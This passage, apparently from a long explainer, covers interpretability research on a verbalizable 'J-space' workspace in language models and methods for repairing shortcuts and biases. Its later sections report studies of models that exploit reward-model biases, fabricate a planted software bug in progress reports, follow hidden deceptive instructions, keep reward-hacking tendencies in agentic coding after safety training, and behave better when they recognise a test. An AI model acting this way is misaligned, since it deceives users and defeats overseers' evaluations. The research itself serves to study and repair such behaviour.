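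To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swap concepts such as "spider" and "ant". They measure how much of each concept's vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reports, instructions and silent steps

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. This is unsurprising, because the method selects directions that lead to words. For a more informative test, the researchers built concept vectors from average activations, without the lens. About 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance was in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest by an equal amount did so in 5%.

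The model can also put a concept in the J-space when instructed. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" rose to the top of the lens output. When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". But the model's control is crude. Mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

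An instruction can also change the J-space without a matching change in the rest of the model's activations. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much more prominent in the J-space. But the output of a Python probe that read only the rest of the activations barely changed, although it changed a lot for real Python code. The model evidently represents the code's language in at least two ways.

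The strongest evidence for silent reasoning comes from questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. "Spider" appears in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

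These swaps might work only because the "ant" vector already contains a little of "6". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as we would expect if the model uses that step to work out the answer. Opus 4.5 showed a similar order when computing (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the lens's ranking in successively later layers.

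### Whether many circuits read the same copy

If a model uses one shared store for many purposes, a single edit to that store should change its answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the store had this effect. When asked for France's capital, language and continent, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues tried the swap with countries, months, animals and numbers, asking four kinds of question about each. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. At the original strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

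Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that a single edit could not have changed all these answers if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country. But the lens averages over many contexts, so one J-lens vector could combine several copies. Suppose the model reads "France" from one direction for geography questions and from another, at right angles to the first, for language questions. The J-lens vector might be the sum of the two. On a geography question, a swap at normal strength would then halve the geography copy of "France" and raise that of "China" to the same level, leaving them tied. At double strength, "China" would be stronger, even though the two kinds of question shared no copy of the country. The successes at normal strength are therefore better evidence of a common copy, and the results for countries are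 impressive.

The model's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, an MLP layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions of the same length. It responds to the output directions of individual neurons about as weakly as to random ones. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space contents from one token to another. The researchers tested these heads by adding a concept to the J-space while the model read a prompt, then asking the model which thought they had injected. Disabling the top 1% of the heads cut correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

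### Skills that bypass the workspace

Many computations ignore the J-space even when it contains relevant information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in various languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they replaced "Spanish" with "French":

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
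| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a word can be in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing. After the swap, the model names one language while writing fluently in another, so it must hold its knowledge of the language in more than one form, and these forms can conflict.

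Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. When the model continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, but no character counts appear in the lens. When asked how long a line is, it answers "46", and the counts appear. Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changes that answer to "65" but doesn't move the line breaks.

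To see what the model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected multiple-choice exams, odd-one-out puzzles, sentiment classification, grammar judgements or finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Performance on analogies, shift ciphers, trivia, translation, summaries and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

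Most of the tasks the model can still do after the removal let it pick from a list or copy from a text, whereas the tasks it does worse on require it to produce its own answer. The removal may therefore damage open-ended writing as well as reasoning. But performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately, which is hard to explain if the removal mainly damages writing. The written steps probably replace some of what the J-space would otherwise hold.

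### Limited room and competition

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in a typical middle layer, but several may belong to the same idea. Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity more directly by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, it soon showed nearly the whole list, including animals the model had not yet reached. The J-space apparently represented the category rather than each individual word. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

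Tasks also compete to some extent. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and solve 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the fruit and the numerical answer rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the lens's top five words in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. When the extra tasks involved two concepts and no arithmetic, the concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict.

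Another experiment tested for ignition by feeding the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they mostly settled on one country or the other. Activity outside the J-space did the same, slightly later and less sharply, so this doesn't establish a special barrier to entering the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who suggested a test of this kind, think the results suggest limited capacity but don't settle whether the limits resemble those in humans.

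### A set, a stream or a workspace

The researchers consider the lens approximate. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and many longer concepts have no vector. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. The early layers may also appear empty because the lens fails there.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the human workspace, but note that the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else in the model and that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass.

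In their reply, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long ask how unified the J-space is. They distinguish a set of representations that the model can report and reason with from a unified stream of them. In a stream, the current contents would influence what enters next, and shared mechanisms would carry all of them to the rest of the network. In a set, some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little interaction between them. They find strong evidence for a set and suggestive evidence for a stream. The copying heads, for instance, score well on average, but each might carry only a fragment of the J-space. A full global workspace would also need specialised modules for the stream to connect, and the experiments did not look for these.

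The wide influence of J-lens vectors is weaker evidence of unity than it seems. The method searches for directions with large effects on later outputs, so it should find influential ones, and each could be influential in a different way.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, believes that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. He argues that a concept that many circuits produce and many others read should have one consistent direction, much as good software has standard interfaces. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, the two may use a private direction instead.

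Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They consider the core claims replicated, although the results were mixed. Tests with multilingual prompts and with typos worked, and swapping concepts had a weak effect on the model's reports. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. "France" and "Paris" may have related directions in this model, in which case a swap could succeed without revealing any chain of reasoning. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of errors in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the J-space's structure is common to all large models.

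### Shared thoughts without shared goals

The J-space can contain thoughts that favour different actions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens. It was much weaker when they started the reply with the model's preferred option, a factual error or a choice that contradicted another person's stated views. It was also much weaker in the model before post-training.

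The model still argued for the rejected option 88% of the time. In nearly all the other cases it stopped. The preference seems to compete with the pressure to continue a sentence consistently, and to lose. However, the Spanish passages show that a word in the J-space may have no effect on the task, so "BUT" could reflect the conflict without influencing it.

The closest thing to a standing goal in the J-space comes from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. When the model began a reply, "reward" and "bias" tended to appear in the lens, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training. Nanda cautions that narrow training may make a model think about the training topic all the time. The words also can't be steering the model towards any particular answer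 to 17 times 23, so their presence doesn't show that one goal directs everything the model does.

The J-space also exists before a model has learned to be the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and its pre-trained version a message from a user whose pain had gone away after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While reading about the pain, the pre-trained model had "pain" and "feels" in its J-space, while Sonnet 4.5 had "unsafe" and "dangerous". Post-training evidently changed the contents of an existing J-space, and further training can change them again.

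Whether the shared workspace serves one set of goals depends largely on the mechanism that selects its contents, which Gurnee and colleagues have not identified. A single process could select whatever helps with one overall aim, or many separate heuristics could each add a result whenever their trigger appears.

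## Repairing shortcuts and internal conflicts

Developers can try to repair a model without settling how unified its goals are, but they need to choose among removal, rebalancing and retraining. In the invented model that placed the Prado in Rome, the landmark head adds 2 to the logit for "Madrid" and the art neuron adds 3 to the logit for "Rome". Removal means ablating the art neuron, which leaves Madrid ahead by 2 to 0. Rebalancing keeps both components but changes their strengths. For example, doubling the landmark head's output puts Madrid ahead by 4 to 3. Retraining adjusts the model's weights until a better mechanism forms, such as an art neuron that stays inactive when the prompt names a building outside Italy.

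Any of these repairs can correct the model's answer about the Prado and still fail on other prompts. Without the art neuron, the model has no basis for answering about Italian landmarks that the landmark head doesn't recognise. Doubling the landmark head's output isn't enough on a prompt where the art neuron adds 5. Retraining on museums may not correct the model's mistakes about cathedrals.

### Removing features a classifier should not use

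Marks and colleagues introduced a removal method called SHIFT in their 2024 paper on sparse feature circuits. They designed it for cases where the training data don't show which of two rules is right. Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a rule based on gender would get every training example right.

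The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, averaged over each biography. To repair it, the researchers found a sparse feature circuit for its performance on the training data. A person then inspected each feature in the circuit, looking at the text that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. If the feature had nothing to do with the task, the researchers set it to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

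The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of these was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature for nursing terms such as "RN". They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Worst group |
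|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained probe | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how often the classifier calls a man a professor or a woman a nurse, which should be near 50%. The last column shows its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

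Half of the people in the test fit the pattern in the training data (male professors and female nurses), and half don't. If P is the first column and G the second, accuracy is P + G − 50% for those who fit and P − G + 50% for those who don't. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time for the first group but only about 25% for the second. Before any retraining, SHIFT lowered accuracy for the first group to 92.5% and raised it for the second to 84.5%.

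The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers couldn't tell what most of them responded to. The table's neuron result comes from an easier version of the task, in which they used labels from the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate. Unlike SHIFT, in which a person chooses what to remove, the concept bottleneck has a person list what the classifier may use, in this case 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The probe receives only the similarity between the biography and each word.

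### Whether simpler methods work as well

*SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT. *SAEBench* (2025) scores a repair by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (A_repaired − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Each A is a classifier's accuracy on the intended task, and A_balanced is the accuracy of one trained directly on that task. By this measure SHIFT scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, in the original experiment. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the task with two larger models. Their accuracies give these scores:

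| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 86% | 13% | 25% |
| Concept bottleneck | 69% | 80% | 96% |
| Sparse probe | 71% | 82% | 97% |
| SHIFT, then retrained probe | 100% | 96% | 101% |

On the Gemma models, SHIFT without retraining did far worse than either simple baseline. Gender probably explains few of the remaining errors, because the gender scores were already 51.6% and 52.8%. More likely, the ablation disturbed other signals that the original probe relied on, and retraining let the probe adjust. The sparse probe also uses sparse autoencoder features, so its success is not evidence against those features.

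The circuit search seems unnecessary for this task. Yin and colleagues ranked the features in a single layer by their weights in a sparse linear classifier, and a person then picked out the ones related to gender. This worked slightly better than SHIFT on all three models, with or without retraining. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, excluding the time a person spent reading features.

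The choice of dictionary matters too. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that a specialised sparse autoencoder raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the two dictionaries were almost level after retraining, at 89.0% and 89.5%. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding sparse autoencoders to ordinary probes, even with scarce or mislabelled data. Simple baselines also achieved similar results in spotting spurious correlations, a task where the autoencoders had at first looked promising.

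The automated test can't settle the question. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) adapted concept removal to measure progress in sparse autoencoders, not to beat the best removal methods. The test is a poor measure of that progress too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the scores of four autoencoders fell during training when the test ablated 500 features. When it ablated ten, two of the four scores still fell. The 500-feature score could also vary so much with the random seed that differences below about 0.09 between two single runs were unreliable.

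If developers already know which concept they want to remove, they may not need a dictionary. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that screen job applicants. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between otherwise identical candidates. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and their written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications.

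To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for each of two groups and took the direction between the averages, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. At every layer, they then changed each activation vector h to

h_new = h + (b − u · h) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If those averages are 5 and 3, every activation's position becomes 4. Setting the position to zero would also erase the difference, but the later layers would receive a value that neither group normally produces. In preliminary tests, zeroing left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

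The edit usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1%, and always below 2.5%. Because the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, these results are good evidence that the repair carries over to new prompts. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on the MMLU exam fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1–3.7% in Gemma-3.

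A developer has to think of race and gender before using this method, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. The biography experiment is a weak test of that advantage, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and so already knew about it.

### Shifting the balance between memory and prompt

Removing one of two conflicting mechanisms makes little sense when both are useful. A model that answers questions from retrieved documents needs its memory to understand them, but it should usually follow a document that is more recent than its training data. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make models follow the document more often by steering them with sparse autoencoder features. Rescaling a few attention heads can also shift the balance between memory and document.

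Earlier methods steer many features at once, chosen because their activity correlates with following the document. Zhang and colleagues found that a single feature sometimes worked better than the whole set. They suspected that many of the others were only side effects of the important ones, and set out to find the "key paths" among them:

1. They rank features in each layer by how well their activity predicts whether the model will follow the document, and keep the top ten that are more active when it does.
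2. They strengthen each of these features by itself on ten example questions, and record which five features in each affected layer become more active as a result.
3. They draw these effects as arrows between features and favour features with many incoming arrows.
4. They test the leading features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer with the most effective feature becomes the key layer, and they steer the leading features there and in earlier layers.

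Steering adds α·v to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where v is a feature's direction and α is a multiple of that feature's highest recorded activation. Steering Gemma-2-9B took 8 features on one dataset and 11 on the other.

The researchers tested only questions on which the model had originally ignored the document, so accuracy without steering was below 3%. They compared their method with SPARE, the best of the earlier methods. The table also shows accuracy on questions where document and memory agreed, which was at least 99% without steering:

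| Dataset and model | Conflict: SPARE | Conflict: key paths | No conflict: SPARE | No conflict: key paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | 68.8% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 99.2% |
| Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 63.8% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Macnoise, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 58.5% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
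| Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B | 43.0% | 75.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%. Average accuracy on the conflicts rose from 56.7% to 66.8%, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where they say SPARE steered the wrong layers. The average gain across the other five rows is 5.6 points. Some of the gain may come from testing features individually on 200 questions rather than from the graph of arrows, since the main comparison doesn't separate the two.

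The features also helped on a harder dataset that the researchers had not used to choose them. Its passages were written to support false answers. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 60% in all three models, while SPARE reduced it to between 11% and 22% in the two Llama models.

Steering had side effects on other tasks. With the features chosen on NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B's score on school maths problems fell from 38.2% to 33.0%, though Gemma's fell by less than two points. MMLU scores hardly changed when the researchers steered only at the last token of the prompt, but when they steered at every token, Gemma's score fell from 69.6% to as low as 60.1%. SPARE did much worse under the same conditions, and the models began to output fragments of web addresses.

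The strongest features made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the document. The repair therefore seems to strengthen reading from the document, and the results don't suggest that it weakens the memory. It also works whether or not the document is right. In NQ-Swap, the correct answer in each passage is replaced with a different one, so "success" means that the model repeats the replacement. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model should follow its documents. Where some documents are unreliable, a better repair would have to make the model use either the document or its memory, depending on the quality of the source.

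### Training a model on reflections it never has to write

Retraining usually rewards better answers directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a less direct method called counterfactual reflection training. It relies on the J-space, which contains words a model is disposed to say. If the model's silent reasoning uses this space, then changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it acts in it.

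The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one, and stopped it at a random turn. At that point they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then deleted the principles from the prompt and trained the model to give that answer without them. The loss covers only the reflection:

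L = − Σ_t log p(r_t | task so far, question, r_1 … r_(t−1))

The r's are the reflection's tokens. Nothing in this loss directly rewards the model for doing the task differently.

The training could still affect how the model does the task, because each token's activations in a transformer depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations for the task are therefore the same whether or not a question follows. When the model writes a reflection, it attends back to those activations, and gradient descent can improve the reflection by changing them. If words such as "honest" become active while the model reads the task, they will also be active when no question follows.

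Gurnee and colleagues tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the first test, an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and planted one in the code. The model had to continue by writing a short progress report. An AI grader scored each report from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. In the second test, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks to increase fees. A score of 0 meant the model refused and told the user about the instructions.

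The researchers then looked for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active in the J-space after training, and ablated their vectors. There were 176 for the first test and 63 for the second. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Original | Original, words ablated | Trained | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

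Training reduced the dishonesty score on the fabricated bug from 0.25 to 0.07, and ablation raised it back to 0.22. The same ablation had no effect on the original model, so the loss of honesty isn't just general damage. The new J-space contents apparently account for most of the improvement.

The second test is less clear, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive. With the words ablated in both models, the trained model still scores 0.25 lower, which is about three-quarters of the 0.33 gap before ablation. Some of the improvement may depend on words outside the researchers' list or on changes that the lens doesn't detect.

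The original model could already write these reflections when given the principles, so the training may have taught it when to use concepts it already had, without creating a new mechanism for honesty. It is also unclear whether the training weakened the tendency to deceive or whether something stronger now overrides it. We would expect the return to 0.22 if the old tendency is still there.

### How a repair can fail

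When a developer removes a component, a backup can take over, as GPT-2's spare name-copying heads do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also miss backup circuits. SHIFT's optional last step carries a related risk, because it retrains the probe on data in which gender still predicts every label. If the person inspecting the features misses a gender cue, or the dictionary leaves it in the error term, the new probe can rely on it more heavily. This evidently didn't happen much in the biography experiments, where gender scores stayed close to 50% after retraining.

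Removing a feature can also harm other tasks that use it. A classifier that only separates nurses from professors doesn't need to represent gender, but a chatbot does, to choose pronouns. Removing the same 55 features from a chatbot might make it less biased about jobs but worse at English. The drop in maths scores after Zhang and colleagues steered their models is a mild version of this problem.

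A tendency that disappears in tests but returns in other settings is the hardest failure to notice. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in coding tasks, and whose misbehaviour had spread beyond those tasks. Safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled a chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" still appeared in the J-space as the model began its reply, though less often than before safety training.

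A repaired model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In one experiment, ablating J-space vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which marked the situation as a test, could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before.

### Testing whether a repair lasts

A sound test would hold out whole kinds of situation that the developers don't see until they have finished the repair. For the biographies, they could choose the features using nurses and professors, then test the repair on surgeons and teachers and on biographies that reveal gender only through a first name. For document conflicts, they should include passages that are wrong, are irrelevant or contradict each other, and decide beforehand what the model should do with each. For reflection training, they could test the model on long agentic tasks where a chance to deceive comes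 up halfway through and nothing in the prompt resembles an ethics question.

Researchers should also compare the repair with alternatives that use the same resources. They should compare reflection training with ordinary fine-tuning on honest progress reports, using the same transcripts and amount of training. They could train a second control model on reflections about something irrelevant, such as code style, to test whether the principles matter or any reflection would work. They should compare feature removal with a difference-of-means edit, a retrained probe with no features removed, and random ablations of equal size. Each comparison should include several training runs and results for the worst-affected group as well as the average. Five reports on the same transcript are not independent cases, so a test with 27 transcripts leaves considerable uncertainty.

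A repaired model could pass all of these tests and still contain the old mechanism. Researchers can look for it by training new probes for gender on the repaired model's activations in every layer after the edit. If a probe succeeds, they can test whether the model uses the information by swapping "he" for "she" in a biography, or patching in the activations from the swapped version, and seeing whether the predicted profession changes. They should also ablate suspected backup mechanisms together, as well as one at a time.

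Developers can also test a repair by measuring how easily the model relearns the shortcut. Suppose a classifier that never had the gender shortcut needs 500 biased biographies to learn it, while the repaired one needs only 20. Most of the old mechanism has then probably survived, and a small amount of later training could reactivate it. If both need about 500, the repair has probably removed at least some of the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Developers should repeat the test after any further training, because that training may undo the repair.
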